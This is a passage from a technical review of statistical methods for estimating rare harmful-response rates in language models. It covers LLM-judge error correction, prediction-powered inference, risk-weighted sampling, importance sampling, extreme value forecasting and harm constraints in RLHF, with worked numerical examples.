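where n is the number of responses that only the classifier has labelled and m₁ is the number of harmful responses in the calibration set. With n = 100,000, m₀ = 50,000 and m₁ = 100, the flag rate contributes 40% of the variance, specificity 60% and sensitivity less than 1%. The standard error is 16 per 100,000, on an estimate of 20. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary observations to each count, much as the Agresti–Coull interval does, and cut off the interval at zero. Here the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 53 per 100,000.

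Without such an interval, a corrected estimate based on a small calibration set can be badly misleading. If the set has 1,000 harmless responses, there is a 61% chance that the classifier flags none of them. The estimated specificity is then 1, and the corrected estimate is 82 per 100,000, which is further from the truth than the raw flag rate. The interval of Lee and colleagues runs from 0 to about 200 per 100,000 in this case, which fairly reflects how uncertain the estimate is.

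Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that the Rogan–Gladen estimator often gives negative results and treats the test's accuracy as known. The second objection applies to how people use the estimator, not to the estimator itself. According to Edwards and colleagues, Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper already gave a variance for error rates estimated from data. Their example shows how much uncertainty in the error rates can matter. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction reduces this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV.

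A more serious objection is that, for a rare harm, the evaluator can get a far better estimate from practically the same labels by ignoring the classifier. If people have labelled 50,000 randomly chosen responses, the evaluator can just count the harmful ones. There will be about 10, which gives an estimate of 20 per 100,000 with a standard error of 6.3 and an exact interval from 10 to 37.

Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which correction beats counting, assuming that classifier labels are free and unlimited. For a rare harm and a sensitivity of 0.80, the number of false flags must be less than about half the number of harmful responses. In the example, the specificity would have to be at least 0.9999. They tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. None met the condition there, but one did on an easier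 benchmark.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is worth using for rare harms mainly when the labels already exist. An evaluator who has measured a classifier's error rates once can use them to correct the counts for later models without more labeling, provided the error rates stay the same.

### When correction increases the error

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 result by the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) than the raw one. Correction removes the bias but divides the standard error by J, so a J of 0.1 makes the standard error ten times larger. In Fiedler's test, two judges graded a small open model, Gemma 3, on biology questions. Their J values were 0.09 and 0.18, and the Rogan–Gladen intervals for the model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to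 1.

For rare harms, correction can increase the error even when J is high. In the running example, J is 0.80 and the raw flag rate is too high by 46 per 100,000. Sampling error brings its typical (root mean square) error to 47 per 100,000. The corrected estimate has a larger error unless the calibration set has at least about 3,800 harmless responses, which is more than many evaluators label for a single harm type.

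Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is a poor guide here because it gives the two equal weight. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 has a J of 0.94, but at a harm rate of 20 per 100,000 it raises about 1,000 false flags for every 19 correct ones. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.99999 has a J of 0.50, but about ten of every eleven flags it raises are correct. The second classifier is much more useful for estimating the harm rate.

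### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine human labels with flags avoids dividing by J. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average prediction of a machine-learning model and subtract its average error, which they measure on a small labelled sample and call the rectifier. For harm rates, let f_j be 1 if the classifier flags response j and 0 otherwise, and let h_j be the human label. With n responses that only the classifier has labelled and m that people have labelled too, the estimate is

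Ĥ = F̂_n − (1/m) Σ_j (f_j − h_j)

Each false flag in the labelled sample lowers the estimate, and each miss raises it. The estimate is unbiased however bad the classifier is. Its variance is the variance of f divided by n plus the variance of f − h divided by m. If the classifier's errors are rare compared with the event, f − h varies little and a small labelled sample is enough.

When harms are rare, however, f − h can vary more than h. In the example, f − h is nonzero for 54 responses in 100,000 (50 false flags and 4 misses), but only 20 in 100,000 are harmful. Subtracting the classifier's errors therefore adds more noise than the classifier removes. With human labels for 50,000 responses and classifier results for 100,000 more, the standard error is 13 per 100,000, about twice that of the human labels alone.

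Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the classifier a weight, λ:

Ĥ_λ = h̄_m + λ (F̂_n − F̂_m)

Here h̄_m is the share of the labelled sample that people marked as harmful, and F̂_m is the share of the same sample that the classifier flagged. If the labelled sample happens to have a higher share of flags than the rest of the traffic, it probably has a higher share of harm too, so the formula lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 removes the classifier from the estimate.

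The best λ depends on how much more likely a flagged response is to be harmful than an unflagged one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that for yes-or-no labels it is

λ* = n/(n + m) × (precision − share of unflagged responses that are harmful)

In the example the bracket is 0.24, so λ* is 0.16 with 100,000 flags and 50,000 labels. As J falls towards zero, flagged and unflagged responses become equally likely to be harmful, and λ* also falls to zero. This answers the objection about small J, because with a weak classifier PPI++ falls back on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes very unstable. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ ones.

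They found a similar gap with real votes from Chatbot Arena, where they used only 40 to 50 human labels per comparison to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Those from Rogan–Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them almost useless for estimating a rate between 0 and 1. In three of the six combinations of judge and models, the uncorrected judge's intervals never contained the true rate.

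But never doing worse than human labels alone is a modest benefit when few of the labelled responses are harmful. For a rare harm, even unlimited flags from the classifier reduce the variance by a fraction roughly equal to precision times sensitivity, which is 0.24 × 0.80, or 19%, in the example. Labelling about a quarter more responses would achieve the same reduction. This product is also a better single measure of a classifier than J for this purpose. It is 45% for the classifier described above with a J of 0.50, and less than 2% for the one with a J of 0.94.

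Like the textbook interval, PPI++ fails when the labelled sample contains no harmful responses. If people label 2,000 random responses, there is a 67% chance that none is harmful, and the estimates of the harm rate, its standard error and λ are then all zero.

### What has to stay the same

The two corrections make different assumptions about how the calibration set resembles the traffic. Rogan–Gladen needs the classifier's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both, but the harm rates may differ. An evaluator can therefore build a calibration set that is half harmful, which makes sensitivity easier to measure. The same set would badly bias prediction-powered inference. With λ = 1, half the labelled responses would be harmful and the classifier would miss a fifth of those, so the method would add about 10,000 per 100,000 to an estimate that should be 20 per 100,000. In simulations,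 Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set while holding the judge's error rates fixed, and only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that resembles the traffic as a whole, which random sampling from the traffic guarantees. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists this as one of the method's core assumptions, along with the classifier's independence from the labelled data. Developers can easily break the second assumption by rewriting a judge's instructions until it agrees with the calibration set. The judge will then make fewer errors on that set than elsewhere, so they need fresh labels for the correction.

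The Rogan–Gladen assumption is hard to satisfy because specificity is an average over many kinds of harmless response. Suppose all the false flags come from borderline material, such as crime fiction, which makes up 1% of the traffic and is wrongly flagged 5% of the time. The overall specificity is then 0.9995. If borderline material makes up 2% of the calibration set, the measured specificity is 0.9990 and the corrected harm rate is below zero, even though the classifier treats every response the same way as before. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups of responses, such as short and long ones, and combining the corrected results, but for a rare harm each group would need its own large sample.

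### Labelling flagged and unflagged responses separately

Random labelling is wasteful because nearly all the labels go to responses that are obviously harmless. A cheaper design samples flagged and unflagged responses separately. It uses the identity

H = F × precision + (1 − F) × r

where r is the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formulas for precision and for 1 − r, which medicine calls the positive and negative predictive values. The evaluator measures both directly and needs neither sensitivity nor specificity.

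Checking the flagged responses takes few labels. Suppose the classifier screens 600,000 responses and flags 396, and people read all 396 and find that 96 are harmful. The classifier then catches harm at a rate of 16 per 100,000, with an exact 95% interval from 13 to 19.5. These 396 labels remove the effect of the false flags, which the Rogan–Gladen estimator couldn't do well with 50,000. The result is also a lower limit for the harm rate, because a person has confirmed each of the 96 harmful responses.

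Labels on flagged responses alone give no upper limit on the total rate of harm. A classifier that catches 80% of the harm at a true rate of 20 per 100,000 and one that catches 10% at a true rate of 160 per 100,000 would both catch 16 per 100,000, and only labels on unflagged responses can distinguish the two cases. In the example, reviewers read about four flagged responses for each harmful one they find. The rate of harm among unflagged responses, r, is 4 per 100,000, so they would have to read about 25,000 of those for each harmful one. If they read 10,000 unflagged responses, they will probably find no harm, in which case the evaluator can say with 97.5% confidence that r is below 37 per 100,000. Adding the upper confidence limit for caught harm gives an upper bound of 56 per 100,000 on the total, with 95% confidence by the union bound. About two thirds of that bound is an allowance for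 missed harm that reviewers have not observed. Measuring r to a standard error of 2 per 100,000 would take 100,000 labels on unflagged responses.

Even so, separate labelling is the most efficient of these designs. The table compares them on the running example with 150,000 responses, of which people label 50,000. In the last design, people label all of the roughly 99 flagged responses and use the remaining labels on a random sample of unflagged ones.

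| Method | Standard error, per 100,000 | What must carry over from labelled responses to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.3 | Harm rate |
| Rogan–Gladen | 16 | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 13 | False flags minus misses, as a share of responses |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 5.9 | Overall mix of responses |
| Separate labelling | 4.3 | Precision and r |

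PPI++ and separate labelling are closely related. Chen and colleagues show that, in large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is equivalent to replacing every flag with the estimated precision and every non-flag with the estimated r. The extra gain in the last row comes from labelling every flagged response instead of the third that a random sample would include.

The evaluator has to measure precision again for each model, because precision changes with the harm rate. If a new model doubles the harm rate to 40 per 100,000, the classifier flags 82 responses per 100,000 and its precision rises to 39%. Using the old precision of 24% and the old r would give an estimate of 24 per 100,000 and miss most of the increase. The evaluator can afford to label a few hundred flagged responses for every model, but usually not tens of thousands of unflagged ones.

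Medical studies also usually confirm the diagnosis only for people with at least one positive result, as Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, which considers the case in which everyone takes two tests. An evaluator could likewise run a second classifier and have people label every response that either classifier flags. If the first classifier flagged 80% of the harmful responses that the second one found, the evaluator would estimate its sensitivity at 0.80. This works only if the two classifiers miss harmful responses independently of each other. Two LLM judges with similar training and instructions will probably miss many of the same responses, which makes the estimated sensitivity too high and the estimated amount of harm too low.

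Human judgements that take less work than labelling don't remove the problem. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study reviewers who only say which of two AI classifiers' verdicts is closer to the truth. They find that the estimate stops converging on the right value if true labels become a negligible share of the data. Comparing verdicts can't reveal the error when both classifiers call a harmful response harmless.

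### When people disagree about the labels

All of these corrections assume the human label is correct, but reviewers also make mistakes, and when harm is rare their false alarms have the same effect as a classifier's. Suppose a reviewer wrongly marks one harmless response in 1,000 as harmful. Among 10,000 unflagged responses, that produces about 10 false reports, while the expected number of responses that are actually harmful is 0.4. Having a second reviewer reread every response the first marked as harmful takes little work and removes most of these errors.

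A second reading doesn't help if reviewers disagree about what counts as harm, as they may well do about harassment or emotional reliance on a chatbot. Suppose three reviewers read 100,000 responses. All three consider 10 harmful, exactly two consider another 20 harmful, and only one considers another 40 harmful. The harm rate per 100,000 is then 10 if the rule requires unanimity, 30 if it requires a majority, and 70 if one vote is enough. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disputes, but they accept that where reviewers systematically disagree, evaluators may have to estimate a distribution of human judgements instead of a single rate. More labels would make the estimate of each of the three rates more precise, but the evaluator would still have to decide which rate the harm limit refers to.

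## The case for special sampling of rare harms

A uniform sample of traffic contains few or no examples of a rare harm. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. If it does, the 3/n rule supports only the claim that the rate is below 3 per million, which is 30 times the true rate. At a billion conversations a day, the same failure would occur about 100 times daily. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that deployment simulation loses resolution for rare failures. Williams and colleagues leave such cases to traditional stress tests, which don't estimate how often a failure occurs.

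The argument for special sampling is that some of the rarest harms are also the worst. One response that helps someone make a chemical weapon could do more damage than thousands of made-up facts, so a method that measures only common failures may miss most of the risk.

A harm rate of 1 in 10 million may come from a tiny risk on every prompt or from a few very dangerous prompts. Sampling suspicious prompts more often helps find the dangerous ones, while importance sampling of responses helps measure a small probability of harm on a given prompt.

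### Sampling risky prompts more often

Suppose a log holds N prompts and each draw selects prompt i with probability s_i. In uniform sampling, s_i is 1/N for every prompt. The evaluator can instead give suspicious prompts a larger s_i, and then divide each harmful response by how over-represented its prompt is:

Ĥ = (1/n) Σ h_i / (N s_i)

The sum runs over the n prompts drawn, and h_i is 1 if the response is harmful. A prompt that is 50 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts for one fiftieth as much. These factors cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every prompt has some chance of being drawn. OpenAI's set of difficult prompts doesn't meet this condition because it contains only prompts that earlier models answered badly. Reweighting therefore can't turn its failure rate into a rate for all traffic.

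The image-sharing site Pinterest has used uneven sampling every day for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score, and the item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its score. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero. An LLM then labels the selected items, and the estimator divides each item's contribution by its selection probability. For three types of content, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn in proportion to views alone.

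The risk score is used only to choose which items to label, so a bad score makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a severe deterioration of the score, the confidence interval became 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value.

Pinterest measures user posts rather than model responses, but the same estimator works for logged prompts. Suppose a classifier marks 1% of prompts as risky, and these prompts produce 90% of a harm whose overall rate is 1 per million. The rate is then 90 per million among risky prompts and about 0.1 per million among the others. The evaluator can evaluate a million responses, and the table shows what happens as more of them come from risky prompts.

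| Share of responses spent on risky prompts | Harmful responses found, on average | Standard error, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (as in real traffic) | 1 | 1.0 |
| 23% | 21 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 45 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 89 | 3.1 |

The last design finds the most harm but gives the worst estimate. It samples only 10,000 of the prompts classified as safe, so each represents 99 prompts, and a single harmful response among them would add 99 per million to the estimate. Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied how strongly the risk score affected selection. Weighting selection by the score narrowed the interval by 46%, but using the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. They advise using the weakest preference for risky items that still yields enough violations.

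Even in the 50% design, 92% of the variance comes from the supposedly safe prompts, although only about 5% of samples will contain a harmful response to one of them. In the other 95%, the estimate is about 0.9 per million and looks much more precise than it is.

This matters most when the evaluator wants to show that a rate is low. If 500,000 supposedly safe prompts produce no harm, the 3/n rule still gives an upper limit of 6 per million for such prompts. A uniform sample of a million prompts with no harmful responses would give a limit of 3 per million for all traffic. Uneven sampling is very good at finding harm and estimating the part that the classifier can anticipate, but it gives a looser upper limit on the rest. The evaluator can only get a tighter limit by assuming that the classifier misses little.

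OpenAI's alignment blog describes a related tool called LASER, which combines simple logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluation. Evaluators can estimate the harm rate from prompts selected this way only if they record each prompt's selection probability and use it to reweight the results. Without that step, the selection can still help them find failures more efficiently.

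### Making harmful responses common

Once the prompt x is fixed, the quantity to estimate is p(x), the probability that the policy π answers it harmfully. If p(x) is 1 in 10,000, then 500 ordinary responses will contain no harmful one 95% of the time. Importance sampling draws the responses from another model, called the proposal, that gives harmful answers more often. Write q(y | x) for the proposal's probability of response y. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

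p(x) = Σ_y π(y | x) h(x, y) = Σ_y q(y | x) × [ π(y | x) / q(y | x) ] × h(x, y)

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the proposal, so the evaluator can estimate it by sampling m of them:

p̂(x) = (1/m) Σ_j w_j h(x, y_j), where w_j = π(y_j | x) / q(y_j | x)

The weight w_j corrects for how much more often the proposal produces response j than the real model does. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every harmful response the real model can. The evaluator needs to know the probability each model assigns to every sampled response, so outsiders who can see only a model's text usually can't use this method.

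Suppose the proposal produces a harmful response half the time and makes every harmful response 5,000 times as likely. Each harmful response then has a weight of 1/5,000. A sample of 500 responses contains about 250 harmful ones, so the estimate is 250/5,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true probability. The relative standard error is 4.5%. Ordinary sampling would need 5 million responses to achieve the same precision.

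Angell and colleagues use a deliberately less safe version of the model being studied as the proposal. They tested this on five small open models with the 313 harmful requests mentioned earlier, comparing importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 proposal responses with brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. The two generally agreed, although importance sampling used 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and it could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. The method also worked for estimating how often models flattered users or made up facts when asked leading but harmless questions, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviours.

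These savings are much smaller than in the idealised example, partly because a real proposal doesn't make every harmful response more likely by the same factor. The test is also weak for very rare harms, where the method is most needed. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the brute-force sample contains one harmful response on average, and the exact confidence interval from one such response runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which brute force found no harmful responses. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible number of ordinary responses.

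In the same experiments, the share of requests that received at least one harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6% with one answer per request to 74% with 10,000, as described earlier. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, it rose from 0.3% to 18%. These percentages are not a good measure of how often the models do harm, because a request with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of receiving at least one in 10,000 attempts. But they do show that a single answer is a poor basis for calling a model's behaviour on a request safe. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama-3.1-8B when each gave one answer per request, but after 10,000 samples its figure was 10 points lower, at 64%.

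### Why the weights become unstable

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight is therefore a product too:

w(y) = Π_t π(y_t | x, y_<t) / q(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the t-th token and y_<t is everything before it. Small differences between the two models multiply over a long response. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two models typically differ by about 10% per token. The logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of 1 over 100 tokens and 3.2 over 1,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, weights typically vary by a factor of about 24 in either direction.

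Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed, it is about 37% of the actual sample at 100 tokens and 0.005% at 1,000 tokens, where a sample of 10,000 would have an effective size of less than one. The problem is likely to be severe for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Angell and colleagues give a formula for reasoning models but tested only models that answer directly, in single-turn conversations.

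Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the variance into two sources:

Var(p̂) = (p²/m) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

In this formula, r is the proposal's probability of producing the event, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different responses that count as the event. In the idealised example, r is one half and χ² is zero, which gives the relative error of 4.5%. Raising r does little to reduce the error if χ² rises faster than r.

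Suppose the model can answer a prompt harmfully in two ways: it gives instructions directly with probability 1 in 100,000, and it puts them in a story with probability 9 in 100,000. The proposal gives direct instructions half the time but tells the story only as often as the model does. In about 96% of samples of 500 responses, the story never appears, and the estimate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true value. In most of the remaining samples, the story appears once, with a weight of 1, and the estimate is about 20 times too high. The estimate is therefore far off in nearly every sample, even though the errors cancel on average.

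The usual diagnostics can't detect this problem. In the samples where the story is missing, the harmful responses can all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is at its maximum. Yang and colleagues make this point about their own method. A high effective sample size shows that the observed weights are stable, but not that the proposal covers unobserved ways of doing harm.

### Measuring events as rare as one in a billion

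To test whether importance sampling works at such low probabilities, Yang and colleagues needed events whose true probability they could calculate. Most of their 319 events are therefore very simple, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the target token. Adding up the target token's probabilities along ordinary responses, until it first appears, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, even if the token never appears. This method provides reliable reference values down to about one in a billion.

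They tested GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and are tiny by current standards. For 50-token texts from GPT-2 and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, ordinary sampling needed about 92 million samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while importance sampling needed about 1,100. Even counting the computation needed to prepare the proposal, importance sampling took about 950 times less computation.

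An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction is useful for judging whether a failure rate is closer to one in a million or one in a billion. It is too imprecise to confirm that a harm rate estimated at 0.5 per million is below a limit of 1 per million.

The gains shrank when the event could happen in more ways. For five events that required three given tokens in any order, importance sampling used at most 196 times fewer samples, and at most 11 times less computation when preparing the proposal was included. For the most common of the five, which occurred in about 0.7% of texts, importance sampling took nearly 150 times more computation than ordinary sampling. Harmful advice can take far more forms than three tokens in any order, so these results are probably a better guide to performance on real harms than the single-token results.

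The events closest to harm in this study are texts that a simple classifier scores as profane based on their tokens. Importance sampling needed fewer samples than ordinary sampling in 44 of 47 such tests. The study is strong evidence that the mathematics can work for events as rare as one in a billion. There is still no evidence that it works at that rarity for a harm defined by meaning in a full-length answer from a large model.

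### Extrapolating to deployment scale

Another approach predicts the rarest cases instead of sampling them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate p(x), which they call the elicitation probability, for a modest number of prompts and use the largest values to predict the largest value in a much bigger set. Let Q(n) be the value of p(x) that one prompt in n exceeds, so that Q(1,000) is roughly the largest p(x) to expect among 1,000 prompts.

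Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. They transform each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten largest scores and extend it. In terms of the original probabilities, this means that

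−log Q(n) = c × n^(−β)

for some positive constants c and β. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many prompts have reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. Each further factor of ten reduces it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%, although no prompt in the test came close to that.

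The forecast is sensitive to a few observations. If the value at 1,000 prompts had been 10^(−4.5) instead of 10^(−4), the same calculation would give 0.3% for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that a model had written to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual largest probability. Across all the prompt set sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

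In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues avoided sampling many responses by calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and searched for keywords that indicated harmful information. The forecasts remained accurate, correctly predicting in 75% of cases whether the largest probability would exceed 50%.

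The largest elicitation probability isn't a harm rate, but another of their forecasts is closely related to one. They also predict the chance that at least one response to n prompts is harmful. Averaged over random draws of the prompts, that chance is

1 − (1 − H)^n

where H is the harm rate. A 10% chance of any harm in 100,000 responses therefore corresponds to a rate of about 1 per million. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error of these forecasts was 1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 20.

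The largest set of separate prompts in these experiments contained 100,000, far fewer than a large service receives in a day. Jones and colleagues expect the linear trend to continue to deployment scale, but they haven't tested that. They also assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and leave changes in how people use the model to future work.

Later studies have changed both what evaluators measure and how they extrapolate. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful response, as Jones and colleagues had suggested, instead of the probability of a specific sentence. They reworded 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, estimated the risk for 30% of these 7,725 prompts, and used those estimates to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but both sets contained rewordings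 of the same requests, so this was an easier test than predicting the behaviour of new users.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* extrapolates across versions of a model instead of across numbers of prompts. It measures how often failures occur in altered versions where they are common, then extends the trend back to the original model. The trend was found empirically and may not hold in other settings.

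Eshra and colleagues developed a method that needs only the model's text. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each of four stages, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. They used this method to estimate how often 10 open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long responses, sometimes with only 200 queries. Because the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, Eshra and colleagues present the results as a controlled comparison of models, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

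### When false alarms are more common than harm

The main objection to all these methods is that they estimate the probability that a response is flagged, not the probability that it is harmful. Yang and colleagues can study events with a probability of 1 in a billion because a program can check without error whether a token is present. An LLM judge is less reliable at deciding whether a response is harmful. If harm has a probability of 1 in 10 million and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless responses, the probability of a flag is about 100 times the probability of harm. More efficient sampling would estimate the flag probability more precisely, but it wouldn't reduce this error.

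Reweighting can magnify the effect of a few false alarms. In the earlier example, where half the responses were to risky prompts, suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 100,000. It will flag about five harmless responses to the supposedly safe prompts, and each will count as almost two responses. Together they add about 10 per million to an estimate that should be 1 per million.

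Special sampling also makes this error easier to correct. In that example, the judge flags about 55 of the million responses, and about 45 of them are harmful. People can read all 55 in an afternoon. Counting only the responses they confirm, with the same weights, removes the false alarms and gives an unbiased estimate of the harm that the judge catches. This check also works for importance sampling, since a proposal that often produces harmful responses gives reviewers plenty of real cases to confirm. Pinterest uses a limited form of it. When its estimate for some type of content rises unexpectedly, experts review the flagged items with the most influence on the result before anyone treats the rise as real.

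Harm that the judge misses remains a problem, because finding a one-in-a-million harm among unflagged responses would require labelling an impractical number of them. Uneven sampling can make this worse if the classifier that selects prompts misses the same kinds of harm as the judge. Those harms will rarely enter the sample, and the judge won't flag them when they do.

### From one prompt to all traffic

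The harm rate is the average of p(x) over real prompts, so an evaluator who measures p(x) for a chosen prompt also has to know how often people send prompts like it. Suppose a model answers one kind of dangerous request harmfully 1% of the time. If one prompt in 100,000 is of that kind, these requests add 1 harmful response per 10 million prompts to the overall rate. If one in 1,000 is, they add 1 per 100,000.

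Deciding which prompts are "like" the chosen one is also difficult. When Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests without trying to trick the model, the probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings. If users chose among those 25 at random, the average probability of a harmful response would be at least 1.1%, more than 80,000 times that of the original wording.

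An evaluator can combine the two kinds of special sampling by drawing suspicious prompts more often, estimating p(x) for each one by importance sampling, and weighting the results:

Ĥ = (1/n) Σ p̂(x_i) / (N s_i)

This method is unbiased if both sets of weights are correct, but most of the responses it samples are repeats for the same prompts. At 1,000 responses per prompt, a million responses cover only 1,000 prompts. If all the harm comes from one prompt in 10,000 and the classifier does not help identify those prompts, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains none of them, and measuring the other prompts more precisely does not change that. Angell and colleagues chose prompts with a substantial risk so that they could check their estimates. They describe sampling ordinary, harmless-looking prompts and estimating rates for that traffic as valuable future work.

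## The case for a statistical margin in the harm limit

A developer who can estimate a model's harm rate can also require that rate to stay below a limit, during training or before release. But because of sampling error, a model that exceeds the limit can pass by luck. Some methods compare the estimate directly with the limit, while others add a margin and accept a model only if an upper confidence bound on its harm rate is below the limit.

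### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the developer then trains the language model to raise its average score. A single score mixes helpfulness with safety, so *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separates the two. It trains a reward model R(x, y) on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model C(x, y) on judgements of harm. The cost should be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

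Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible response, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ τ

They set τ to 0 in the first of three rounds of training and to −3 in the other two.

The same approach works with harm rates in place of average cost and a separate limit for each harm type. The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn each limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier:

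L(π, λ) = E[ R(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − Σ_k λ_k ( H_k(π) − τ_k )

The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the model that training started with, π_ref, and β determines how much that matters. The multiplier λ_k is the price, in units of reward, of one harmful response of type k. Training alternates between changing the policy to increase L and updating each multiplier:

λ_k ← max( 0, λ_k + η (Ĥ_k − τ_k) )

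Here η is a step size. Each multiplier rises while the estimated rate for its category is above the limit and falls while the rate is below it. Suppose the limits are 50 per 100,000 for harassment and 5 per 100,000 for self-harm, both multipliers start at 1, and η is 0.02 for each harmful response per 100,000. In the first update below, the estimated harassment rate is 80 per 100,000, so the harassment multiplier becomes 1 + 0.02 × (80 − 50) = 1.6.

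| Update | Harassment rate | Harassment multiplier | Self-harm rate | Self-harm multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1.60 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 60 | 1.80 | 9 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.60 | 5 | 1.06 |

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a formula for the best policy when the multipliers are fixed, for any number of constraints. This policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp( (R − Σ_k λ_k h_k)/β ) and rescales the results to add up to one. If β is 1, raising the harassment multiplier from 1 to 1.6 reduces the odds of a harassing response, relative to a harmless one, by 45%.

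Dai and colleagues used a single multiplier, λ, and updated its logarithm by adding α × λ × (average cost − τ) each time, which keeps λ above zero. In the second round they started with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.04. An average cost of 2, 5 above the limit τ, would have raised λ to 0.55.

### The case for the plain estimate

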